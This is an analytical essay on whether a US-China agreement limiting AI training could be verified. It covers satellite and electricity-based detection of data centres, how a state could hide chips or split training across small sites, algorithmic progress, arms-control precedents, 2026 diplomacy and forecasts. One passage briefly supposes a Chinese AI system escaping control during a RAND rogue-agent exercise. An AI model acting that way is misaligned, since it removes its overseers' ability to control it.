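A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, all of which turns into heat. The building can be small, at about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A small building with a row of cooling towers therefore stands out in a satellite photograph.

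Smaller data centres look ordinary. One with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

The 10 MW limit comes from a single study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that classifies buildings from satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. The largest of those drew 3.2 MW, so the test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, and the true limit could be lower. It could also be higher for some designs, even when the owner is not trying to hide the site. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group finds data centres, notes that Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

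Electricity records have similar limits as a way to find hidden data centres. Researchers estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Factories, cryptocurrency mines and large hospitals also use a lot of power around the clock. A government that wanted to hide a data centre could generate its power on site and leave no trace in the utility's records.

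Open research is getting better at locating AI compute. Earlier in 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten reported that 15% of the world's total had been located. By 3 December, Epoch AI estimated that it had located 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the located sites are American. Researchers often start with a news report, a planning document or a company announcement, then use satellite images to help confirm what is there. Outsiders can do some of this in China too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers a Huawei site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, and puts its computing capacity at 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre.

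Researchers have not located the other 54%, but most of it is not deliberately hidden. Much of it is probably in sites below 100 MW, which get less attention. An agreement would oblige governments to declare such sites, and intelligence agencies can use methods that Epoch AI cannot. But data centre owners have had little reason to conceal their sites, so locating 46% was much easier than verifying an agreement would be.

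Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a government is actively hiding its chips, nobody could confidently rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. Their rough upper limit for a single secret cluster is a million chips, which is about how many worldwide researchers may be unable to trace to an owner.

A government could also cheat by splitting a project across several data centres, and developers are getting better at this kind of distributed training. Scher and Thiergart describe 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, so satellites could miss it. If splitting the work raised the cost by 30%, as in their example, a government that badly wanted the model would probably pay. A project with 100,000 chips might therefore avoid detection by satellite even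 if algorithms did not improve.

Splitting the project gives inspectors more chances. If each site independently had only a 10% chance of exposure, perhaps through a whistleblower or a careless purchase, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 would be exposed. The sites would not be fully independent, since the same security service would guard them all. Still, small chances of a leak add up across many sites, so informants could matter more than satellites.

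Because of these problems, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. Most data centres contain no AI chips, and some run classified government networks that no state would open to foreign inspectors. For the same reason, Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI data centres inside sensitive military sites.

### How small a violation could be

Whether the 10 MW limit is good enough depends on what the agreement forbids. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare cap training runs, and the caps differ by a factor of a thousand (see table). The times in the table assume that a hidden site runs 10,000 H100s at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed.

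| Largest training run allowed | Number of proposals | Time for the hidden site to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 1 | 1.5 days |
| 10^25 operations | 1 | 15 days |
| 10^27 operations | 2 | 4 years |

A site barely large enough to detect could break either of the two stricter rules before inspectors could organise a visit. Even a site with 1,000 H100s, which looks like any other commercial building, would pass 10^25 operations in about five months. The looser limit is much easier to enforce by searching for buildings, because breaking it would take either a very large site or many years.

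So a strict agreement has to depend almost entirely on knowing where the chips are. Good satellites do not help much if a few thousand missing chips are enough for a violation. A loose agreement can tolerate more missing chips, but it allows more capable models, and its limit will gradually become too high as algorithms improve.

### How long the tools would take to build

Scher and Thiergart estimated in late 2024 how long it would take to get each tool ready. They assumed that governments would make a serious effort and that cheaters would have the resources of a major state.

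| Tool | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Register of who owns AI chips and where they are | Under 1 year |
| Inspections to count chips in declared data centres | Under 1 year |
| Satellite searches | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre | Under 2 years |
| Fingerprints of permitted work, based on power use and data traffic | Under 2 years |
| Secure processor and sealed box added to existing chips | 1 to 3 years |
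| Location checks that time a chip's replies | 2 to 4 years |
| New AI chips with stronger built-in security | 2 to 5 years, including time to replace older chips |

Location checks that are adequate for export controls may not be enough for an agreement between the US and China, because either government might be able to extract a chip's secret key even if smugglers cannot. Scher and Thiergart therefore allow much longer for location checks than the six months that IAPS thought possible.

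Work has barely begun on the verification tools that will take longer to develop. In 2025 Baker and colleagues wrote that developers had yet to build or properly test many of the technologies verification would rely on. Their paper gives no dates but lists the research that has to come first, such as finding ways to detect tampering in a chip's design and to tell from a data centre's internal traffic which jobs it ran.

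Inspectors can replace some of the missing technology. Until chips can securely report their own activity, inspectors can live at the data centre, watch the chips through cameras and read the code. Relying on inspectors makes verification possible sooner but requires much more of each government, because inspections have to be more intrusive the less technology is ready when an agreement begins.

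### How quickly the need for compute is falling

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. This makes violations smaller and easier to hide. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that now takes N chips will be within reach of a site with L chips after

**log(N/L)/log(g) years.**

Suppose a dangerous capability currently takes 100,000 H100-equivalents, and satellites can find sites with 10,000 or more. If the number of chips needed fell by a factor of three each year, as researchers used to assume, it would drop below the detection limit in about 2.1 years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, collects three estimates close to this rate, including one from the head of Anthropic.

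More recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year when it includes post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, estimates between 16-fold and 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025, depending on the method. It forecasts about 20-fold for the following year.

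| Estimate | Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time to drop from 100,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Older estimates | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 1 year |
| Epoch AI, 80% range | 2-fold to 50-fold | 3.3 years to 7 months |
| MIRI, best guess | 20-fold | 9 months |
| MIRI, 80% range | 2-fold to 200-fold | 3.3 years to 5 months |

The ranges are wide because the data are poor. AI companies often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks go out of date too quickly to measure long-term trends. Scores can also exaggerate progress if developers train their models to do well on the tests.

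A limit on training might also slow the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Epoch AI argues that much of the improvement comes from better training data, including data that stronger models generate. In one early case of distillation, a small model kept 97% of a larger one's abilities with 3% of the training compute. If an agreement stopped developers from building stronger models, cheaters could copy only the models that already exist.

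Some improvements also work better in larger training runs. One study that Epoch AI discusses found that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design in tiny training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. If this is typical, a small secret project would benefit less from new methods than the headline rates suggest, and a ban on large runs would make such methods harder to discover. But the study used very small models and extended the trend far beyond them. AI systems that do AI research could also raise the rate of improvement, and a hidden data centre could run them too.

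The estimates describe how quickly others can repeat what a leading developer has already done. Nobody knows how much compute reaching a capability for the first time will take. An agreement that prevented the first dangerous model would therefore be in a stronger position than one that tried to stop a second government from reproducing that model.

Once a dangerous model exists, others may be able to use it without training their own. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best downloadable model was only six or seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. Running such a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Scher and Thiergart warn that keeping a model's weights in a few secure places may be the only way to monitor how people use it. Once a developer publishes the weights, limits on training can't stop people from using that model.

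### How quickly new chips outnumber old ones

The growth of the chip stock has the opposite effect. If every new chip had a monitoring feature, chips without it would quickly become a small share of the total. When the total grows by a factor of s each year and few old chips break, that share after t years is 1/s^t.

The commonly assumed value of s, 2.5, describes growth in the computing power sold each quarter. It would reduce the share to 40% after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. Epoch AI reports that this growth in sales has slowed from about sixfold in 2023, and the total stock can grow at a different rate while sales are speeding up or slowing down. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that the stock tripled in 2025 and expected similar growth in 2026. By November, Epoch AI's estimate of yearly growth in compute capacity was 2.6-fold.

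| Yearly growth of the stock | Without the feature after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold, if growth slows | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 2.6-fold, latest estimate | 38% | 15% | 6% |
| 3-fold, as in 2025 | 33% | 11% | 4% |

Most of the stock of AI chips is recent because people keep buying so many new ones, not because they throw old ones away. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that chips shipped in the last two years would be the majority even if chips lasted forever. Older chips make up a shrinking share of the total, but nearly all of them still work.

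The starting date also matters because unmonitored chips accumulate while secure ones are being developed. Suppose it takes two years to develop a chip that is secure enough for an agreement. At the latest growth rate, the world would acquire almost six times as much unmonitored computing power in that time as it has now. It would take another 2.4 years for the older chips to fall below 10% of the stock. That is close to the upper end of Scher and Thiergart's estimate for new chips. Adding a secure processor to existing chips would be faster, but inspectors would have to find the chips first.

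A falling share of hidden chips is also less reassuring than it looks, because people can achieve more with each chip over time. Epoch AI's best guess is that hidden chips making up 6% of the stock after three years could by then train a model that would take 1,000 times as many of those chips today. If the agreement is meant to prevent a fixed danger, such as a model that helps people make biological weapons, that danger depends on the number of hidden chips and how well people can use them, not on how many other chips are monitored.

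The share matters more if the danger comes from having the most powerful AI. A secret project with old chips would keep falling further behind rivals that could run the same algorithms on many more new chips. But this protection disappears if the agreement caps everyone's training runs. The monitored chips would be held to the cap, so a modest hidden stock could produce the most powerful model in the world.

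Fast AI progress can help or hurt verification, depending on its source. If progress comes from buying more chips, monitored chips make up a larger share of the total sooner, but better algorithms and data make hidden chips more dangerous even if no one buys more. Recent progress has involved both, and the best guess is that software improves tenfold a year, much faster than the chip stock grows.

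### Could verification be ready in time?

Scher and Thiergart judge that verifying many agreements is "likely feasible, even if it is needed very soon", although they say the great majority of the methods are years from being ready. They can hold both views only because they assume an extraordinary political effort, comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 but worldwide. Governments that committed to that extent could send inspectors at once and develop the technology later.

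This optimism is well founded for large, declared data centres. Verification there mostly involves counting, watching and recording, and states have done similar things with nuclear weapons. The optimism is less convincing for hidden chips. Scher and Thiergart do not expect much from searches for secret data centres either, and hope that tracking chips from the factory will make up for this. But nobody has kept a complete record of the chips already made.

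The first inventory is therefore the weakest point, and delay weakens it further. If about a million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 were untraceable, the same share would be about 2.6 million a year later and 6.8 million a year after that. With algorithms also improving tenfold a year, the hidden chips' effective computing power would grow 26-fold for each year governments waited. Better records could reduce the untraceable share, but record-keeping would have to improve extremely fast to keep up with that growth.

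An agreement could also tighten its limits over time. At a tenfold yearly improvement, a cap of 10^27 operations would have to fall to 10^26 after one year and 10^25 after two to keep ruling out the same models. Inspectors could at first enforce the cap by looking for very large sites, but two years after signing, a hidden site could break the lower cap in two weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest studying whether bans on certain research could slow the improvement, but their effect is unknown, and ideas would be even harder for inspectors to track than chips.

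More capable AI would also change how hard it is to cheat and to catch cheating. Scher and Thiergart note that planners expect the most serious attack on a data centre to involve about 1,000 skilled people working for several years. A government with expert-level AI might instead use 100,000 AI agents. Security features in hardware would be especially vulnerable because nobody can quickly replace millions of chips after someone finds a flaw. AI could help inspectors too. For example, a system that both governments trusted could examine secret code and report only whether it broke the rules.

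A record of where chips go would be useful long before either government agreed to inspections. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart recommended closely tracking existing chips and their resale, because whoever enforced a later agreement would otherwise have to find them all at once. The United States could track American chips without China's consent. But the register that the Chip Security Act would allow would cover only exported chips, and most of the world's AI chips are inside the United States.

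## Does rivalry make a verified agreement more or less likely?

Rivalry gives the United States and China more reason to want limits on each other's AI, but it also makes both governments less willing to admit inspectors to check those limits. In 2026 they restarted official talks on AI, agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents and spoke of joint safeguards, but they have not announced any inspections.

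### Why agreements with inspections are rare

Rivals rarely agree to limit their forces, even though building up equally leaves both poorer and no safer. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute this to the need for inspections. Inspectors have to see enough to be sure that the other state is complying, but what they see may also help their own government threaten it. Sometimes any inspection thorough enough to verify compliance would reveal too much, so the deal fails even though both sides want it. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

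Suppose inspections have a chance q of catching a state that cheats. The state gains G if it goes unnoticed and loses P if inspectors catch it, so it can expect a net loss from cheating as long as q is above G/(G + P).

Inspections that catch more cheating also reveal more secrets. Suppose they cost the inspected state qS, where S is the harm from inspections thorough enough to catch everything, and that mutual restraint is worth V to it. It will then accept inspections only if q is below V/S. A deal is possible when

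**G/(G + P) < V/S.**

If G = 3, P = 2, V = 2 and S = 4, inspections must catch more than 60% of cheating, but neither state will accept inspections that catch more than 50%. No deal is possible, even though both states want restraint. If restraint were worth 3 to each state (V = 3), both would accept inspections that catch up to 75% of cheating, and a deal would be possible.

Rivalry can make a deal harder or easier. A deal is harder when a state sees a bigger advantage in secretly getting ahead (a higher G) or expects its rival to exploit whatever inspectors learn (a higher S). It is easier when a state fears an unlimited race and so puts a higher value on restraint. In the example, doubling G to 6 would cancel the benefit of raising V to 3, because inspections would then have to catch more than 75%.

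Fear of AI itself helps a verified agreement more than fear of the other country does. It raises the value of restraint without making the rival's inspectors more threatening. It may also lower G, because a government that expects to lose control of a secret project has less to gain from starting one.

### Why AI is a hard case

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply this reasoning to AI in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They think the prospects for arms control depend on how easily inspectors can tell military from civilian uses, and on how widely a technology has spread through the economy and the armed forces.

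Inspecting AI would probably expose more secrets than inspecting warships or nuclear technology. Warships look different from cargo ships, so monitoring them reveals little else. Civilian and military nuclear technology are harder to tell apart, but they are confined to a few facilities, so an inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency who visits a power plant learns almost nothing about the country's conventional forces. By contrast, the same AI model can serve a company or an army, and both use AI for many purposes, a combination that Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone" for arms control. To find out what a model is for, inspectors would probably need its algorithms, its training data and the plans for using it, which would expose military and commercial secrets well beyond the model itself.

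They also expect AI to make other weapons harder to identify. A warship that steers itself needs no crew quarters, so it could pass for a freighter.

Engineers could respond by designing checks that reveal less, such as rerunning logged work on a trusted cluster that reports only whether the results match. In the calculation above, cutting S from 4 to 2 would make even very thorough inspections acceptable, and the original deal would work without any increase in fear or goodwill.

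Whether this reply succeeds depends on what the agreement limits. A ban on certain military uses requires inspectors to learn a system's purpose, which they cannot do by measuring computing alone. A cap on the size of training runs applies whatever the purpose, so inspectors would not need to separate military from civilian work. The dead zone is therefore a much stronger objection to the ban than to the cap. But even a cap would require each country to disclose where its chips are, which would help the other target its data centres. Both governments would also have to trust the verification equipment, some of which is years from ready.

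### How Washington and Moscow came to accept inspectors

For decades the Soviet Union rejected inspections on its territory, calling them a cover for spying. Then, in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km and to let each other's inspectors check. American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

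Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted to reduce the burden of the arms race, which gave Moscow more reason for restraint than before. The Soviet Union had also taken a smaller step in 1986, when it agreed to inspections of military exercises in Europe. The treaty's terms helped too. It banned a whole class of missiles, so finding even one would prove a violation, and inspectors did not need an exact count. Much of what they saw was about to be scrapped anyway.

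The worry about secrets persisted even as relations improved. Washington had proposed inspections almost anywhere at short notice. When Moscow became more open to the idea, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors could demand entry to sensitive American sites. Washington then settled for inspections at agreed places. This fits Coe and Vaynman's argument well, since both governments clearly wanted the treaty by then.

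The treaty still allowed the Soviet Union to build the SS-25, a longer-range missile with a stage that resembled one in the banned SS-20. Inspectors at Votkinsk X-rayed sealed canisters to distinguish the two missiles without dismantling them.

Inspecting AI would be harder than inspecting missiles. The X-rays only had to distinguish two known missiles, whereas a model can have uses that even its developer has not thought of. Inspectors would also be examining chips that the host country intended to keep using, so each visit would reveal something about that country's current strength. Inspections do not last forever, either. Those under the 1987 treaty ended in 2001, and the treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile.

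### A cartel instead of a treaty

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that governments should keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI and stop trying to limit AI itself. They want the leading states and companies to form a cartel that sets the standards. Military systems might carry a cryptographic mark, run on separate chips and networks, and record their decisions in a form people can follow. Members would audit one another and demand the same standards from any country that wanted their military AI or protection.

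Deliberate choices have made similar technologies easier to tell apart before. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos, where they could survive an attack, and kept the space rockets above ground. This made the missiles easy to recognise, although neither country did it for the sake of arms control.

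Leading states could gain from the arrangement because visible weapons deter rivals better and can still be limited later. Companies might join to avoid losing customers. The American chemical industry took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside could have cost it $600 million a year. The nearest model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries agree on rules for civilian nuclear sales and apply stricter ones to outsiders. The group shut India out of sensitive technology until 2008.

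The plan would not detect secret military projects, where a security dilemma would be worst. A mark shows that a system's owner has declared it to be military, but a government hiding a military project would leave the mark off, so a missing mark does not prove that a system is civilian.

Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel would work only if a cheating member's secret lead were short and not very valuable. They assume that the first country to reach AGI would not gain the power to eliminate its rivals. If that assumption is wrong, the cartel would break down when the two governments most needed it.

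They also argue that no single country could impose rules on AI, because AI lacks the chokepoints of technologies that depend on specialised factories. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that only a handful of firms make advanced chips. A cartel could enforce its rules by cutting off the chip supply of members that broke them, except that the United States already uses this power against China, the member the cartel would most need.

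According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested on 30 November that AI laboratories agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text.

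Chinese developers would have to join eventually, because they are only months behind and could soon overtake American laboratories that had stopped at a limit. Anyone can apply the measure, perplexity, to a model that a Chinese company has published for download, but outsiders cannot test a model that an American or Chinese laboratory keeps to itself. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in December that the measure is easy to game. Gaming would be a much bigger problem between rival states than among companies that trust each other.

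### What the two governments agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks stalled when Trump returned to office, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

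The US and China returned to the idea of AI talks during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a "protocol" on best practices, meant to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. Trump said he and Xi had discussed possibly working together on guardrails. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to launch government-to-government talks on AI, but neither side published an agenda.

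Expectations for those talks were low. Paul Triolo thought they might settle some basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). On 9 September, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported Bessent's warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. Eleven days later, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks that also covered AI. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, contains one sentence on AI despite its headline, and no details.

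Xi's visit to Washington later that week produced something more definite. The White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, according to its official summary, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. Both governments announced the channel and promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump was still reluctant to add guardrails because he feared the United States could lose its lead.

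By 10 November Bessent was describing a fuller programme. He said in a speech that the US and China expected to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep those models under human control (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. It also quotes Xi's call for closer coordination against AI safety risks, but does not mention joint guardrails or military AI. The White House had not released an account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared soon after the meeting.

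The two larger promises came from American officials the next day. Trump told reporters that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). He did not say what the guardrails would be or give a timetable. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military operation that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

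| Meeting | Outcome | Who announced it | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Government talks on AI | Both governments | Whether officials meet |
| Washington, September | Regular dialogue on AI | The White House | Whether officials meet |
| Washington, September | Channel for AI incidents | Both governments | Whether anyone answers, but not whether the other side reports every incident |
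| Shenzhen, November | Action plan for relations in general | The Chinese government | Whether a plan appears |
| Shenzhen, November | Joint guardrails on AI | Trump | Nothing until they have some content |
| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in major military action | Bessent | Very little without access to military command systems |

The incident channel could be useful even without inspections. In a crisis like the one in RAND's exercise on rogue AI agents, Beijing could use it to quickly deny responsibility for a cyberattack, or to warn Washington that a Chinese system had escaped control. Washington would still have to decide whether to believe either message.

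The published descriptions leave out what counts as an incident, how quickly a government must report it and who would answer the call. Each government also has a reason not to report incidents, because doing so reveals what its systems can do, though this problem is milder than it is with inspections.

The military promise is even vaguer. Nobody has defined a "major" operation, and an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds would technically count as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations. To check compliance, inspectors would need access to some of each country's most secret systems, and a government could change the software after they left.

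A promise to keep a human in the loop may still hold if nobody can check it, as long as neither side wants to break it. No government wants its own software to start a war by mistake. But Liao says China's armed forces have also sought to use AI to decide faster than their enemies. Keeping a human in the loop slows decisions, so the promise is most likely to fail in a crisis, when speed looks most valuable.

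### What Chinese officials and scholars say they want

Chinese statements support AI safety talks in general terms. In Shenzhen, Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control", in Xinhua's translation. In May, China's foreign ministry said that China and the United States, as major AI powers, should work together on AI development and governance. Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presents these as opposing approaches, but Trump was objecting to worldwide rules, and he has said he would accept moderate ones agreed with Xi.

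The Fudan researchers think the US and China share a national security interest in keeping terrorists and criminal networks from using AI for attacks. They are less pleased with Bessent's plan to put American values into AI standards and spread them around the world, which they see as a contest over who sets the norms.

They also tie AI safety to chips, which they consider the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI talks. They expect China not to accept conditional American licences as a substitute for "fair market access". According to Fudan University's article, the rule requiring H200 chips to pass through the United States for testing increased Chinese fears of tampering and backdoors.

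Other Chinese scholars emphasised carrying out what the presidents have already agreed. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Wu Xinbo, a dean at Fudan, called for more contact between working teams. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said in the same article that Washington had to deal with the friction caused by its new chip rule. Global Times is a state newspaper, so these comments are better evidence of Beijing's public line than of what officials would accept in private. None of these scholars suggested letting foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

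### Chip curbs and AI talks in the same week

On Monday 16 November Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to rented American chips, and on Tuesday Beijing threatened countermeasures. On Wednesday Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). On Thursday the chip rule took effect and the two presidents discussed AI safety.

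Beijing continued the talks despite the new rule, which suggests that rivalry does not always block cooperation. It has responded differently before. In July 2024, for instance, it suspended nuclear arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. Alicia García Herrero, the Natixis economist, argued in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that Beijing needed Trump to prevent further export controls. On that view, the rivalry made the summit friendlier, though it did not make any commitment easier to verify.

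There is better evidence for shared fear of AI, at least as an explanation for the talks in May. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos helped build momentum just before the summit. Chinese officials first dismissed the model as hype or an excuse to deny China access, but then began to worry that such systems could threaten Chinese telecoms and infrastructure. Bessent also spoke before the summit of a "step change" in the power of one language model.

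But part of the Chinese fear, according to Lee, was that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed. That gives Beijing reason to want rules on misuse, but also to build its own tools as fast as it can. She expects it to do both. Relations had also been improving since the trade truce of October 2025, months before Mythos. That may have made talks possible, and Mythos may have given the two sides something urgent to discuss.

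Bessent treats safety and competition as separate. He told CNBC that the military promise had "nothing to do with competition", The Straits Times reports, and said in the same interview that the United States was tightening its chip limits. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention chips.

The separation is incomplete, however. Bessent leads the American side of the AI talks, and his department helped write the chip rule. Trump reportedly put off tougher chip limits before the trip, telling reporters he did not want to "insult China just before you get there". Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the Nvidia scandal had probably made AI safety talks less likely, because Chinese officials could see the fight inside the administration and "don't really know who they can talk to".

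The view that rivalry and AI diplomacy run on separate tracks still fits 2026 better than the alternatives, probably because the promises on AI required so little of either government. Neither had to give up any chips or open a building to inspectors. A verified agreement would end that separation. China would have to declare all its AI chips, including smuggled ones, which would show Washington where its export controls had failed. The United States would have to admit Chinese inspectors to data centres run by companies that accuse Chinese developers of copying their models.

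Washington could also offer export licences for chips in return for inspections, and the Fudan researchers' emphasis on chips suggests that Beijing would ask for something similar. Export controls would then help produce an agreement, but only if Beijing still wanted American chips badly enough to accept inspections and believed that Washington would keep selling them.

Congress may soon pass the Match Act with the defence bill. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that the act's limits on chipmaking machines would probably be "a pretty big red line" for China. If the act passes and Beijing keeps the AI dialogue going, that would be strong evidence that the two governments can discuss AI safety while fighting over chips. If Beijing suspends the dialogue, that would show that even talks without inspections depend on the state of the rivalry.

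## How would faster AI progress change the odds of each measure?

Faster AI progress would probably make chip tracking and tighter export controls more likely. It could make a verified agreement more or less likely, depending on whether the two governments become more afraid of AI or of each other. Forecasters have estimated the odds of several of these measures, but not separately for fast and slow progress, so estimating the effect of speed requires explicit assumptions.

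### Forecasts for chip rules

In June 2026 the Chip Security Act looked unlikely to become law. 535.fyi's *H.R. 3447 — Chip Security Act* (2026), the output of a statistical model of Congress, put its chances at 10%. By the model's estimates, the House would easily pass the bill if it voted, but the chance of a House vote was only 17%, and the chance of the bill then getting through the remaining stages was 58%.

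Prediction markets were more optimistic, but hardly anyone had traded on them. According to BetaPoly's *Which bills will become law in 2026?* (2026), the betting site Polymarket gave a chip security law a 60% chance in mid-May. The bets totaled $46, from seven traders according to Struct's *Will Export-control chip security become law this year?*. A law on licensing AI chip exports had a 34% chance, though nobody had bet on it. In July 2025, *Chip Security Act becomes law in 2025* (2025), on the play-money site Manifold, gave 42% odds, but the bill did not pass that year.

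By December 2026 the outlook was much better. On 3 December, Brendan Steinhauser put the chance of at least a couple of the pending chip bills passing as high as 65%, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*. Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group with an interest in the outcome. The bills that pass also might not include the one on tracking.

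Steinhauser's estimate was out of date within hours, after the last senator whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to put all three bills in the annual defence package. Eastland writes that this "greatly increases the odds" that they become law, and that the bills had already survived the stage at which the White House usually lobbies for final changes. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill, because he wants more military spending and money for the war with Iran. The odds are therefore probably well above 65%, although Congress still has to vote.

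Much of this rise had little to do with AI capability. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) attributes the bills' momentum in November to the Democrats' election victory and the Nvidia scandal. Sponsors from both parties cited Nvidia when they called for the bills to pass.

The forecast odds of new export controls also fell during 2025, while AI kept improving. *Forecasted Questions*, from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, includes a question on whether the United States would introduce new or expanded controls on AI chips, cloud access or model weights that year. The consensus forecast fell from 55% in May to 10% in December. Forecasts like this tend to fall as the deadline approaches, but Washington was also loosening its controls on chip sales that year.

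### Forecasts for an agreement

In June 2026, 144 forecasters on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions, gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. An older Metaculus question, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), covers any treaty that controls or monitors AI development. In August 2025, its forecast was 17% by 2030, 26% by 2035 and 36% by 2040.

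Manifold's question *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* sets a much stricter condition, a halt or ban with serious enforcement by the end of 2033. About nine traders put the probability at 23% in March 2026.

If the chance is the same every year, all three forecasts are roughly 3% to 4% a year. This is odd, because an enforced halt should be much harder to achieve than a treaty that only monitors AI. Forecasters may be predicting whether a big AI agreement will happen and paying little attention to its terms. The Manifold figure may also mean very little, since so few people traded. The question with the 9% forecast does not require inspections, so the chance of a verified agreement before 2029 should be lower than 9%.

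### A worked example

The table gives the chance of each measure in three cases: fear of the rival dominates US-China relations over the next five years, fear of AI itself does, or neither does. The numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

| Dominant mood | Tracking mandate | Tighter export controls | Verified agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of the rival | 70% | 70% | 2% |
| Fear of AI | 60% | 30% | 25% |
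| Neither | 30% | 30% | 3% |

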